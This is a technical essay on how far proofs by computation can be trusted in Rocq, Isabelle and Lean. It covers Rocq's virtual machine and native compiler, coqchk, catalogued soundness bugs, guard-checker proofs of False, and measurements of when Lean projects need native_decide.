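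Both evaluators can save a lot of time. The Pocklington test showed this for the virtual machine, and compiling to machine code brings a smaller further gain. One example in *Using coqnative compiled files in other files*, a discussion among Coq users, proves that the integral of sin(x + eˣ) from 0 to 8 lies within 10⁻⁸ of 0.34740017. The proof took 10.0 seconds with the default evaluator (the virtual machine) and 2.0 seconds with `native_compute`. When another participant tried the same proof, Rocq fell back to the virtual machine. Support for `native_compute` still varies between installations. According to Rocq's release notes, version 9.2 of March 2026 restored it for builds with OCaml 5, but only on some x86 computers.

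The fast evaluators are sometimes the wrong choice. Melquiond gives the example of comparing fact 15 with 15 × fact 14, where fact is the factorial function on unary numbers. Kernel evaluation can unfold fact 15 once and stop, because the two expressions then have the same shape. The virtual machine computes normal forms, and the normal form of fact 15 contains more than 1.3 trillion applications of successor. Native evaluation suits goals like test(1000003) = true, where the program takes a lot of computation but returns a small answer.

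Rocq has also added some of the features that Gonthier listed as missing from Coq's language. Version 8.10 added machine integers, 8.11 floating-point numbers, 8.13 arrays and 8.20 strings. Melquiond calls these additions a conservative extension of the theory, meaning they shouldn't make any new statement about the old types provable. All three evaluators use fast code for operations on these types, much as Lean's kernel uses GMP for arithmetic, so even kernel evaluation relies on some machine arithmetic being correct.

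In Rocq's logic, changing an element of an array produces a new array and leaves the old one unchanged. Copying the whole array each time would be slow, so Rocq overwrites the element in place and keeps the old version as a list of differences from the new one.

### A cast in place of an axiom

A cast is a mark inside a proof term that assigns a type to an expression. Rocq uses casts to select the evaluator: `t <: U` selects the virtual machine, `t <<: U` selects the native compiler, and `t : U` leaves the comparison to kernel evaluation. The earlier proof that 1,000,003 is prime would look like this, with `eq_refl true` as Rocq's proof that true = true:

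```
test_sound 1000003 (eq_refl true <: test 1000003 = true)
```

The kernel again has to compare true = true with test(1000003) = true, but now it uses the virtual machine, following the procedure in Coq's kernel file *vconv.ml*. If the propositions are already the same expression, the kernel accepts the cast immediately. Otherwise it compiles and runs both, then compares the results piece by piece. Two constructors match if they have the same numerical tag and their components match. To compare two functions, the kernel applies both to new variables and compares the outcomes. A wrong answer can therefore come from the comparison as well as from the run. If the bytecode compiler fails, Rocq prints a warning and uses kernel evaluation instead.

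`vm_compute` and `native_compute` leave a cast only when the user applies them to the goal. The Rocq FAQ's *What can I do when Qed. is slow?* warns that `vm_compute in H`, which simplifies a hypothesis H, leaves no instruction for the kernel. The tactic finishes quickly, but at `Qed`, which sends the finished proof to the kernel, the kernel has to repeat the work and can take very long. The FAQ suggests stating the simplified form as a separate equation and proving it with `vm_compute`. Even on a goal, the usual `vm_compute; reflexivity` runs the program twice, once in the tactic and once in the kernel. The user can avoid the tactic's run by inserting the cast directly with `vm_cast_no_check`.

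`Print Assumptions`, the Rocq command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, doesn't mention casts, because a cast only chooses how to apply the conversion rule, which is already part of the logic. Rocq describes a theorem without axioms as "closed under the global context", and a reader who sees this can't tell whether checking the proof took one addition in the kernel or an hour of running machine code. The reader has to look for the casts in the proof term.

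| | Lean since 4.29 | Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| What runs the program | the tactic | the kernel, whenever it checks the proof |
| What the proof term contains | an axiom with the result | a cast that names the evaluator |
| What the axiom report shows | one axiom for each computation | nothing |
| What the compiler translates | the source text, with any replacement annotations | the kernel's own definitions |

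Rocq does better in the last row because its evaluators have no counterpart to `implemented_by` or `extern`, so someone writing a proof can't replace a definition with other code. They still choose which program to run, but the code that a reader has to trust is the same for every proof: the two evaluators, the fast operations on built-in types, and the OCaml and C tools underneath. Lean's axiom report does make native evaluation easier to notice.

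### Checking the proof again with coqchk

A reader who doesn't want to trust the evaluators can run `coqchk` (now called `rocqchk` in Rocq's manual), a separate program that rechecks the proofs in compiled library files. When a proof contains casts, `coqchk` repeats each computation by kernel evaluation rather than rejecting the proof or relying on the casts' results.

The procedure in `vconv.ml` first tests whether the virtual machine is on. If it is off, the procedure passes the two propositions to the ordinary conversion test. In Rocq's source code, the checker starts with the virtual machine off and always keeps the native compiler off. The code seems to let the person running the checker turn the virtual machine on, so anyone who reports a successful check should say that they left it off. A library file can't turn it on, because the checker ignores the file's settings for the two evaluators,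 although it does take some other settings from the file, such as whether to check that recursive functions terminate.

This second check can be slow. One small test file contains the proof

```
eq_refl 16 <: (1002 ^ 201) mod 17 = 16
```

The statement is true because 1,002 is one less than a multiple of 17, and so is every odd power of it. Coq's normal compiler compiled the file in 0.35 seconds, while `coqchk` took 6.4 seconds even without rechecking the arithmetic library. At the same ratio, an hour on the virtual machine would take 18 hours in `coqchk`, and at the ratio of the largest Pocklington test it would take five days. One Coq user's 50,000-line project compiled in about half an hour, but `coqchk` had not finished after 24 hours.

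If `coqchk` does finish, the trusted base for that proof no longer includes the virtual machine or the native compiler. Lean's independent checkers can't do the same for a `native_decide` proof, because it contains an axiom instead of a computation they could repeat. But `coqchk` is less independent of Rocq's kernel than nanoda is of Lean's. It reuses the kernel's modules, so a bug in the shared code can make both programs accept the same false theorem.

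### The evaluators in Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers publish a list of bugs that could make a stable release accept a false theorem. The version of this list, *critical-bugs.md*, that came with Coq 8.20.0 in September 2024 covers releases since 8.0. It has 55 entries, not counting one in an appendix for bugs that were probably never exploitable. Twenty of the 55 involve the virtual machine or the native compiler.

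| Evaluator affected | Entries |
|---|---|
| virtual machine only | 11 |
| native compiler only | 4 |
| virtual machine and native compiler | 3 |
| both of them and kernel evaluation | 2 |
| neither fast evaluator | 35 |

The 35 entries in the last row mostly concern the type checker, the module system and universes (the levels that stop a type from containing itself). A proof that avoids the fast evaluators could be affected by at most 37 of the bugs, while a proof that uses them could be affected by all 55, about 50% more. The actual risk depends on the version and the features a proof uses, and one of the 20 evaluator bugs never reached a release. Still, the count supports Monniaux and Boulmé's warning about the two evaluators, although most of Rocq's known soundness bugs are in other parts of the system.

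#### Different things with the same label

The virtual machine uses numbers to tell the constructors of a data type apart. In a type with more than 256 constructors, two of them could get the same number. If constructors c and d share a number, the comparison finds no difference between them, so the kernel accepts `eq_refl c` as a proof that c = d. But the user can define a function that maps c to the proposition True and d to False. Applying this function to both sides of c = d gives True = False, and since True has a proof, so does False. The bug dated from version 8.1, and the developers fixed it in 2015.

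The native compiler had a similar problem with names. It wrote the Greek letter α in its OCaml code as `__U03b1_`, after the letter's Unicode number, but `__U03b1_` is also a valid Coq name. A user could define α as True and `__U03b1_` as False, and the generated program would use the same name for both. The bug affected only version 8.5 and its first patch release. Pierre Letouzey fixed it in May 2016.

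#### Wrong arithmetic

The virtual machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, and each instruction has to remove, or "pop", the values it uses. In old versions, the code for 31-bit arithmetic was missing some pops. As a simplified example, take 10 − (2 + 3), with 10 at the bottom of the stack. The addition should replace 2 and 3 with 5, so that the subtraction uses 10 and 5. If the 2 stays on the stack, the subtraction uses 2 and 5 and gives −3. Cătălin Hriţcu found the bug, and Maxime Dénès fixed it in September 2015.

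More recent versions had bugs in operations on 63-bit integers. From 8.10 to 8.19, the virtual machine gave wrong results for large shifts in `addmuldiv`, an operation that shifts bits from one word into another. According to the list, a user could hit this bug by accident. Versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 also multiplied wrongly on 32-bit systems. The list rates this bug as critical because it made every computation with the standard library for large numbers unreliable on those systems.

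The developers originally listed the multiplication bug as a virtual machine bug. In *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a user reproducing old bugs with a copy of Coq built in June 2024 found that this was wrong. The test multiplied 2³² by 2³¹, which gives 2⁶³. Coq returns such a product as two words, (h, l), representing h × 2⁶³ + l, so the right answer is (1, 0). On a 32-bit build of Coq 8.10.0, ordinary evaluation, `vm_compute` and `native_compute` all returned (2, 0). Another participant agreed that the bug had been misclassified.

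The 8.20.0 list has the correction and names all three evaluators. But it still lists the affected versions of `coqchk` as "none", giving the reason that `coqchk` has no virtual machine. This doesn't fit the corrected entry, because `coqchk` relies on kernel evaluation, which was also wrong. The three evaluators share a multiplication routine, so comparing their results can't reveal an error in that routine.

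#### Floating-point numbers and arrays

Some faults could do more than return a wrong Boolean. The virtual machine's interpreter is written in C, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory. In version 8.13.0, floating-point operations could do this, and an attacker could use it to run arbitrary code. Because the kernel runs in the same process, the attacker would no longer need a proof term that passes the kernel's checks. Version 8.13.1 fixed this problem, but until 8.13.2, changing an array could still have the same effect when evaluation was stuck on an unknown.

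Another memory fault affected both fast evaluators until 8.14.1. OCaml stores floating-point numbers directly in their array, but most other arrays hold pointers to their elements. An array that contains both a floating-point number and an unknown x, which the evaluator represents by an accumulator, fits neither format. If the evaluator reads a pointer as a number or a number as a pointer, the result is meaningless at best. Ordinary programs seldom mix numbers and unknowns, but an evaluator used for proofs has to handle such mixtures. Guillaume Melquiond found all three memory faults.

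Rocq's method of storing old and new versions of an array also had a bug. Suppose b is array a with one element changed. Rocq keeps b's contents in memory and stores a as a difference from b. It must undo the change to compare the two, but from 8.13 to 8.16.0 the comparison could use the changed contents for both, so different arrays came out equal. The bug affected all three evaluators and `coqchk`.

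In Rocq versions 8.11 to 8.17.1, `native_compute` had a bug in the step that turns a result back into an expression. That step could read a function as an arbitrary floating-point number, and Jason Gross found that this led to a proof of False.

#### Comparisons and stored results

In versions 8.5 to 8.16.0, the native compiler compared the wrong parts of two function types. The list describes the risk as "systematic", meaning it didn't depend on a rare feature, yet the bug survived through twelve release series. Regular use of an evaluator evidently doesn't reveal every bug, perhaps because most users apply it to goals that are true and have a simple form.

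The virtual machine also stores the values of local variables to avoid recomputing them. Until version 8.17, a tactic could leave a wrong value in this store. Debian's *bug_16957.v*, a copy of Rocq's regression test for the bug, has a goal of False and a number x with no value yet. The test tries x = 1, runs `vm_compute`, and undoes the attempt. It then sets x to 0 and runs `vm_compute` on the statement that x = 0 implies False. The result should be "0 = 0 implies False", which is no easier to prove than the original goal. A faulty version still had 1 in its store and could produce "1 = 0 implies False", which is easy to prove. To get such a false step past the kernel, a user apparently had to combine it with an unsafe tactic in an unusual kind of definition.

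#### The two without a fix

Two of the evaluator bugs had no fix in 8.20.0, and both go back to version 8.1. In the first, the virtual machine can write beyond its memory when it handles very large records or functions with very many stored variables. With OCaml 5 it goes into an endless loop instead. In the second, some unsafe tactics can produce an ill-typed term and evaluate it before the kernel has checked it. Both fast evaluators rely on their input being well-typed and can corrupt memory when it isn't.

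According to the list, the second bug should do nothing worse than crash Rocq unless somebody exploits it deliberately. That is reassuring if the proof comes from a colleague, but much less so if it comes from a stranger. `coqchk` doesn't run tactics or, by default, either fast evaluator, so neither bug affects it.

### Proofs of False without an evaluator

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to search for proofs of `False` in Rocq and found seven. At least two relied on bugs in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that checks that recursive functions terminate, and needed neither `vm_compute` nor `native_compute`.

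Like Lean, Rocq must rule out circular proofs by endless recursion, so its guard checker requires each recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the input. OSV's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a gap in this check. When several functions called one another inside another recursive function, the checker decided which arguments stayed the same from call to call by examining only each function's calls to itself. If f called g and g called f, an argument could grow on the way and still count as unchanged. Someone could then define a number that equals its own successor, which contradicts a basic theorem about numbers. VulnCheck, a security company, credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding the bug.

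VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits the same two people. Here, a recursive function passes itself to another recursive function, which applies it to a value that isn't smaller. The guard checker didn't follow the call. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, this produces a type that equals its own negation, from which False follows without tactics or axioms. Version 9.2.0 fixed both bugs. Before that, `Print Assumptions` reported both proofs of False as closed under the global context.

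Other proofs of False reported in 2026 didn't depend on an evaluator either:

| Fault | Part of Rocq | Credited to | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between several recursive functions go unchecked | guard checker | Stérin and Brossard | 8.20 until 9.2.0 |
| A function passes itself to another recursive function | guard checker | Stérin and Brossard | all before 9.2.0 |
| Rewriting a type leaves the guard checker with outdated information about it | guard checker | Leray and Brossard | up to and including 9.2.0 |
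| A check that a module switches off stays off after the module ends | universe checking | Gilbert and Brossard | up to and including 9.2.0 |

The guard checker's entry with outdated information comes from VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*. For the universe bug, VulnCheck notes that Rocq's status command reported the check as on while the kernel accepted terms that violate it. Vasilev (2026) reported that bug to the Linux distribution Fedora in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, and Fedora closed the report in October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

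`Print Assumptions` has a gap that was still open in August 2026. A user can switch off universe checking, prove `False` inside a module, and have Rocq copy the result into another module in a way that loses the record that checking was off. `Print Assumptions` then lists no assumptions. VulnCheck reports that `coqchk` does reject the compiled file.

These cases don't show that the evaluators are free of bugs, since people and models find bugs mainly where they look. The guard checker is an attractive place to start because it has only about 1,000 lines of code and a bug in it can lead straight to a short proof of False. A memory fault in the virtual machine more often causes a crash, and turning it into a false theorem takes further work. Still, avoiding `vm_compute` removes only some of the risks of trusting a Rocq proof. Rocq's notes for version 9.1, from September 2025, had already listed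 fixes for several other inconsistencies in the guard checker.

### Isabelle's three methods

Isabelle belongs to the LCF family that Harrison defended. Its kernel has no conversion rule that would let it run a Boolean checker during type checking. Users can prove a statement by computation with one of three proof methods, `code_simp`, `normalization` or `eval`.

All three start from code equations, which are theorems that specify how to compute a function. For list length, the equations are that the empty list has length 0 and that adding an element raises the length by 1. Isabelle usually takes these equations from the function's definition. The user can supply faster equations but has to prove them, as with Lean's `csimp` rules.

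`code_simp` uses the equations to rewrite the statement until it becomes True. Every rewriting step goes through the kernel's inference rules, so the method adds nothing to the trusted base. It is also the slowest of the three and may be too slow for long calculations.

`normalization` translates the equations into ML, the language Isabelle is written in, and runs the result. Like Rocq, it uses normalisation by evaluation, so it can handle unknowns and prove, for instance, that the reverse of the list [a, b, c] is [c, b, a] for any a, b and c. The kernel doesn't check the run. Isabelle turns the result into a theorem through an oracle, a function allowed to create theorems without a proof. The user therefore has to trust the translation, the ML compiler and the code that turns the answer back into a statement.

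`eval` generates an ordinary ML program and is usually the fastest. The statement can't contain unknowns, because the program must return true or false. This method also uses an oracle, and it adds the code generator's settings to the trusted base. Users can change these settings with the `code_printing` command, which replaces an Isabelle function with ML code. This can speed up arithmetic, because ML's built-in integers are much faster than numbers built from Isabelle's definitions. But Isabelle doesn't check that the ML code agrees with the function. If a user maps addition to ML's subtraction, `eval` can certify that 2 + 2 = 0.

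| Method | How it computes | Unknowns allowed | Added to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| `code_simp` | rewriting through the kernel | yes | nothing |
| `normalization` | compiled ML, with normalisation by evaluation | yes | translation, ML compiler, conversion of the answer |
| `eval` | an ordinary ML program | no | code generator, ML compiler, user's replacements |

`eval` is thus the method most similar to `native_decide`, since both let a user replace a logical function with unverified code. Like Lean, Isabelle also makes this dependence visible. It marks each theorem that depends on an oracle, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles behind a theorem. The list shows that a proof used `eval`, but finding out which ML code replaced which function requires reading the `code_printing` commands in the source files.

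## Measuring whether a proof needs native evaluation

Authors usually turn to native evaluation because they have found the kernel too slow or assume it will be. Several Lean projects from 2026 published enough figures to test that assumption. The kernel could never have finished the computation in some of these projects, but in others it would have finished with another minute or a differently written loop.

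### The same proofs in both modes

*Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (Florath, 2026) compares the same proofs with and without native evaluation. The proofs concern covering codes, which can answer questions about football pools. If eight matches have three possible results each, how many tickets guarantee that at least one has no more than one wrong prediction? A code published in 1989 shows that 486 are enough. To confirm this, a Boolean checker goes through all 3⁸ = 6,561 possible outcomes. For each outcome, the Lean file stores a hint naming the one prediction to change, if any, and the checker confirms that the resulting ticket is one of the 486.

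An option in the project switches these checks between plain `decide` and `native_decide`. Florath measured three files on a server with 512 GiB of memory:

| File | Kernel mode: time | Kernel mode: memory | Native mode: time | Native mode: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small explicit codes | 99.5 min | 58.7 GiB | 24.0 s | 3.76 GiB |
| Small lower bounds | 103.1 s | 7.46 GiB | 57.1 s | 3.63 GiB |
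| The 1989 codes for six, seven and eight matches | 77.1 min | 357.0 GiB | 37.7 s | 3.75 GiB |

Native mode was about 250 times faster on the small codes and 120 times faster on the 1989 codes. These times cover whole files, including work that is the same in both modes, so the gap between the evaluators must be wider. But `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's run, so it might take much less than 77 minutes and is worth trying before native evaluation.

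Memory is a harder limit than time here, because most people could wait 77 minutes for a final check but few have a machine with 357 GiB to spare. The switch at least lets the author use native mode for daily work and kernel mode for the published result. A sceptical reader with a large enough server can then repeat the kernel run. For the lower bounds, native mode saves only 46 seconds, which is a poor reason to enlarge the trusted base.

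*A Lean-Certified Proof of K_8(4, 2) = 23* (2026) uses the same switch for another covering code. Its main file needs 143.40 GiB in kernel mode and less in native mode. But another part of the proof turns a SAT solver's LRAT certificate into a proof term. Lean spends its time there parsing the certificate, building the term and type-checking it. Native evaluation would do little to speed up these steps, so an author should measure how long each part of a proof takes before switching to native mode.

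### Explicit proof terms against a native checker

*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) compares two ways of bringing a solver's certificate into Lean. The solver works on pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, such as 3x + 5y ≥ 4. Its certificate derives new constraints from old ones until it reaches a contradiction. One rule divides a constraint by a number and rounds up the right-hand side, so 2x + 2y ≥ 3 gives x + y ≥ 2, because x + y is a whole number.

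The first method builds an explicit proof term. Szeider proved a lemma for each rule, and PBLean applies the matching lemma for each step of the certificate. The kernel checks the finished term, so the proof needs no extra axiom. The second method, computational reflection, uses `native_decide` to run a Boolean checker on the whole certificate.

Szeider timed both on Paley graphs. The vertices of such a graph are the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a suitable prime p, and two are joined if their difference is a square modulo p. Each theorem states that the graph has no set of k vertices without an edge between them. The timings below are from an Apple M2, with a limit of 60 seconds for explicit proof terms:

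| p | Lines in the certificate | Explicit proof terms | Native checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 17 | 66 | 2.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 29 | 233 | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 37 | 554 | over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 53 | 1,848 | over 60 s | 3.5 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | over 60 s | 200.5 s |

Explicit proof terms therefore stop being usable somewhere between 233 and 554 lines, if usable means under a minute. At these sizes the limit is time. Between 66 and 233 lines the time grew faster than the certificate, and at the same rate of growth 554 lines would take about a minute and a half. With thousands of constraints, the accumulated proof terms exhaust the memory. For certificates of up to 233 lines, avoiding the extra axiom takes 19 seconds or less.

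The timings don't include a third option, running the same checker in the kernel. This would probably be slow, because the checker keeps its constraints in a hash map, and the `implemented_by` annotation that replaces the map with an array only affects compiled code.

Szeider's claim that the annotation improves performance "without weakening the proof" is true of the soundness theorem, but that theorem is about the hash map, and the compiled checker uses the array. Szeider also equates PBLean's trust basis with that of `bv_decide`, but a careful reader would also have to review PBLean's annotation, which comes from outside Lean's core library.

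### What makes a computation too slow for the kernel

**Number of steps.** *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has. One example counts the ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes. For a 4 × 4 board, the proof includes an LRAT certificate with only 99 steps. The kernel takes 24 seconds to check it, 1,500 times as long as the 16 milliseconds compiled code takes. For a 6 × 6 board, the kernel needs more than 64 GB of memory. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which addresses a different problem, puts the speedup from native evaluation at 100 to 1,000 times.

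These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the kernel will take. If a check takes a tenth of a second natively, the kernel will probably need between ten seconds and a few minutes, which is acceptable for most proofs. If it takes an hour natively, the kernel will need between four days and two months, and may well run out of memory first.

Compiled code can read or change any element of an array in one step. In Lean's logic, an array is a wrapper around a list, so the kernel has to go through the first 999 elements to reach the thousandth. An algorithm that relies on arrays or hash maps can therefore slow down in the kernel by much more than the usual factor, and the slowdown grows with the size of the data.

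Natural numbers are the exception, because the kernel uses GMP for arithmetic on them. A proof can take advantage of this by packing many small facts into the bits of one large number. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026), which proves bounds on how often small patterns occur in large graphs, uses such bit masks in two of its seven certificate files and proves every generated lemma with `decide +kernel`. count-catcher also packs its data, putting 63 clauses of a formula in one number below 2⁶³ so that compiled code can process them all with a single machine instruction.

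**Certificate size.** The kernel can only evaluate data that Lean has loaded as an expression. This becomes a problem at sizes far smaller than those in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026), where one experiment feeds 174 TB of certificates into Lean. The native checker reads them in blocks while the solver is still running, and no file holds all the data.

count-catcher uses this streaming method too, and it rules out kernel evaluation at any speed. The function that supplies the blocks has a name and a type in Lean's logic but no definition, so the kernel has nothing to unfold. The soundness theorem holds for every function of that type, which means that a bad certificate can't prove a false theorem. But a function in the logic always gives the same answer to the same question, and code that reads from a pipe might not. Fichte and Szeider therefore list one more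 thing to trust: that the native code returns each block exactly once.

A computation's recursion pattern can keep the kernel from finishing it, even when the computation is tiny. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) analyses tournament results from the Pokémon trading card game. It lists the win rates of 14 types of deck against each other, 196 numbers in all, and proves that certain mixtures of decks form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by switching. The proof compares each deck with the opponent's mixture. This takes a few hundred multiplications, yet plain `decide` got stuck or timed out.

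Ramos and Soria blame `Fin.foldl`, the library function they used for loops, because the kernel doesn't unfold it efficiently. They call this an engineering bottleneck and expect that the kernel could do the check if they rewrote the loops to recurse on the structure of a list. Since `Fin.foldl` counts up to a fixed number, Lean 4.27's changes to recursion or a switch to `decide +kernel` might also help without rewriting the loops.

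### Necessary or only convenient

Fichte and Szeider's largest theorem needs native evaluation. It states that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof adds up 737 separate counts, uses 7.9 TB of certificates, and took 90 hours of Lean time. Even if the kernel were only 100 times slower, it would take about a year, and it could not access the streamed data.

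Showing that the kernel can't run one program doesn't show that it can't check the theorem, because a different proof may not need native evaluation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* proves that the usual kind of scheme needs at least 23 multiplications to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices of bits. Its native computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, or 55 years on a single processor, so repeating it in the kernel is infeasible. But the paper also describes a second proof, in which the kernel evaluates every check.

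At the other end, `native_decide` saves a little time or effort on small case checks. These include the lower bounds for covering codes, the shorter Paley certificates and probably the card-game equilibrium. The two smallest files in the flag algebra project contain 15 generated lemmas each. The kernel does all the checks, and Lean compiles each file in about 16 seconds with 2.4 GB of memory. Larger searches can stay in the kernel if they divide well into separate parts. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids `native_decide` and divides its work into 3,204 certificates.

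Native evaluation is still useful while a proof is unfinished, because it gives fast answers. Ramos and Soria found 14 bugs with Lean during development, 11 of them win rates they had copied incorrectly. Several times `native_decide` returned false on the equilibrium, which helped them find the incorrect entry. If the author replaces the tactic before publication, readers don't have to trust the compiler.

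### How much of a result depends on it

Authors report their use of native evaluation in different units, and the numbers are easy to misread. In the card-game study, 145 of 2,627 theorems (5.5 per cent) use `native_decide`, but these include the main findings, which are all the results on equilibria and on how the popularity of each deck should change. The other 2,482 theorems mostly concern the rules, the cards and supporting definitions. Ramos and Soria counted by searching the source text, which finds only direct uses. This method would miss any theorem that depends on the compiler only because it cites one of the 145.

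Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality*, report 1,215 axioms from native evaluation behind a single theorem. It states that for any positive numbers x₀, …, x₁₀,

> Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂) ≥ 0,

where i runs from 0 to 10 and the indices start again at 0 after 10. The proof reduces this to showing that two polynomials are never negative when their variables aren't. For each polynomial, a certificate writes a multiple of it as a sum of terms that can't be negative. Lean has to confirm that the two sides have the same coefficients, which takes 40,373 comparisons, and that 606 matrices of up to 184 rows have the property that makes the terms non-negative. The certificates occupy 54 MB.

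The count of 1,215 axioms mostly reflects how the proof is divided. The proof uses Lean 4.29, which creates one axiom for each native computation, and it checks the pieces separately before combining them. A single large computation would have produced one axiom and required just as much trust in the compiler. For the same reason, the Latin square theorem has 1,474 such axioms, while count-catcher's proof of Dedekind's number M(7), a count of Boolean functions, has two.

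Guo and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't depend on Lean. Two Python programs check the same certificates with exact arithmetic, together taking less than nine seconds on one processor. If Lean's compiler had produced a wrong answer, these programs should have found the faulty certificate. They aren't entirely independent, because they use FLINT, a number library that also relies on GMP. They don't check that the certificates imply the inequality, but Lean's kernel does. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) instead uses Lean as a third check on its data, alongside two ordinary programs. The Lean check consists of 472 theorems proved with `native_decide`, covering about 170 MB.

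*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) counts its uses of native evaluation by program. The conjecture, from 1996, is about finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. It states that every extension of one finite field to a larger one contains an element whose powers give every non-zero element of the larger field and which also produces a certain kind of basis over every field in between. Earlier work had settled some cases. Hellwig's proof of the rest relies on large finite computations, which 25 Boolean checkers carry out by native evaluation. The kernel verifies the soundness theorems and does the smaller computations itself.

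Hellwig's project still used Lean's older mechanism, so all 25 checkers appear in the axiom report as the same two general axioms. Comparing those two with Guo and colleagues' 1,215 would be very misleading. Hellwig's list of checkers is more informative because it identifies the programs the compiler has to run correctly. It also shows which checkers each result depends on. One corollary depends on six, and part of another depends on none.

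An audit that runs after every change confirms that none of the project's own functions used by the checkers has an `implemented_by` or `extern` annotation. The audit matters because AI models wrote the whole formalisation, and Hellwig reviewed the main statements and definitions but not the rest of the code. The annotations in Lean's own libraries remain in the trusted base.

### Twelve million test certificates

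When the kernel can't run a checker, the author can at least test it, as Fichte and Szeider did on a large scale for count-catcher. Each count-catcher certificate describes a circuit that is supposed to be equivalent to the formula and gives evidence for the equivalence. The checker computes the number of solutions from the circuit.

Fichte and Szeider first built 46 certificates by hand. The checker rejected all 24 that violated one of its conditions and accepted the other 22, which were valid but unusual, such as one for an empty formula. They then generated certificates from small formulas and made altered copies with one change each, for a total of 12,143,324 certificates including the originals. For every formula, they found the correct count by trying all assignments. The checker accepted 1,553,855 of these certificates, and the count was right every time.

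This test can catch two kinds of error that the soundness theorem can't. The theorem relies on Lean definitions of a solution and of a count, and Lean would still accept the proof if one of them were wrong. Comparing the results with brute-force counts would probably reveal the mistake. The test also runs the compiled checker, so it exercises the compiler, the runtime and the replacement annotations on the program that the theorems depend on. If the certificates were independent random samples, twelve million trials without a wrong acceptance would put the error rate below about one in four million, with 95 per cent confidence.

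That rate applies only to certificates like the ones in the test, which came from formulas small enough to count by brute force. The tool's largest theorem about a benchmark formula has a count of 1,681 digits. Lean's runtime handles numbers of that size through a different code path, which uses GMP.

Fichte and Szeider found a bug that appears only with large numbers in `cpog-check`, an unverified checker written in C. The program reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 valid certificates. It stores large numbers in base 10⁹ and simplifies them by dividing out powers of 2 and 5, but it chose the power by looking only at the last base-10⁹ digit. For 1,000,001,024 that digit is 1,024, so the program would divide by 1,024 and throw away the remainder, although the whole number isn't divisible by 1,024. Numbers below a billion have only one such digit, so they come out right. The smallest count that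 the program got wrong was about 8.3 × 10¹⁸, so a test on small formulas could easily have missed the bug.

Random changes also poorly imitate someone looking for a mistake. Three of the checker's conditions never caused a rejection among the twelve million generated certificates, and a fourth caused only two, so the evidence for these four conditions comes almost entirely from the few certificates built by hand.

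## How native evaluation in Lean has certified false statements

Fichte and Szeider's twelve million certificates never drew a wrong answer from Lean's compiled code. Other users have found wrong answers in other parts of Lean, and one is enough to prove anything. Suppose that a function f returns 0 on input 0 by definition, but the compiler uses a replacement that returns 1. The kernel then proves the upper equation by conversion, and native evaluation certifies the lower one:

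> f(0) = 0
>
> f(0) = 1

Together they give 0 = 1, which contradicts a basic theorem about natural numbers, and every other statement follows from the contradiction. Users have reported several mismatches of exactly this form:

| Expression | By definition | In compiled code | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mod 0 | 1 | 0 | January 2021 |
| 0 − 1 in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | 1 | October 2025 |
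| sum of the array [1, 2, 3] up to position 5 | 6 | 0 | December 2025 |
| one byte of a string, taken from far beyond its end | the empty string | the whole string | September 2026 |

In the 2021 case the kernel itself called the compiled code, while the other three needed `native_decide`. Apart from the subtraction, the cases involve inputs that a programmer would normally avoid. Many languages raise an error for 1 mod 0, but a function in Lean's logic has to return something for every input. The definition therefore returns a value chosen by convention, and the fast version has to return the same value.

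### Wrong replacements and a wrong optimisation

The library function `Array.foldl` combines the elements of an array from left to right, for instance by adding them, and accepts optional start and stop positions. cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, used it to sum a three-element array with a stop position beyond the end. The definition uses the end of the array instead, so it adds all three elements. The faster version that `implemented_by` substitutes returned the starting value, 0.

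Henrik Böving posted a fix within an hour. As cmlsharp read it, the fix kept the fast version's answer, so both versions now treat such a range as empty. The next day another participant reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found that the repaired function crashed when the start position was also beyond the end.

A proof that the two versions agree would have prevented the original bug, and cmlsharp suggested adding such proofs to the library. However, the fast version stores positions in machine words, so it is correct only for arrays whose length fits in one. Lean's documentation guarantees that every array's length does, but nobody can prove this inside the logic, where an array can have any length. At best, one could prove that the versions agree when the array is short enough. Such a proof would still be useful evidence, but `csimp` requires an equality without conditions.

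Other replacements in the core library have had similar faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025) lists a fix for `String.prev`, which steps back one character in a string. The compiled version didn't match the definition. Another fix concerns `String.next` at position 2⁶³ − 1.

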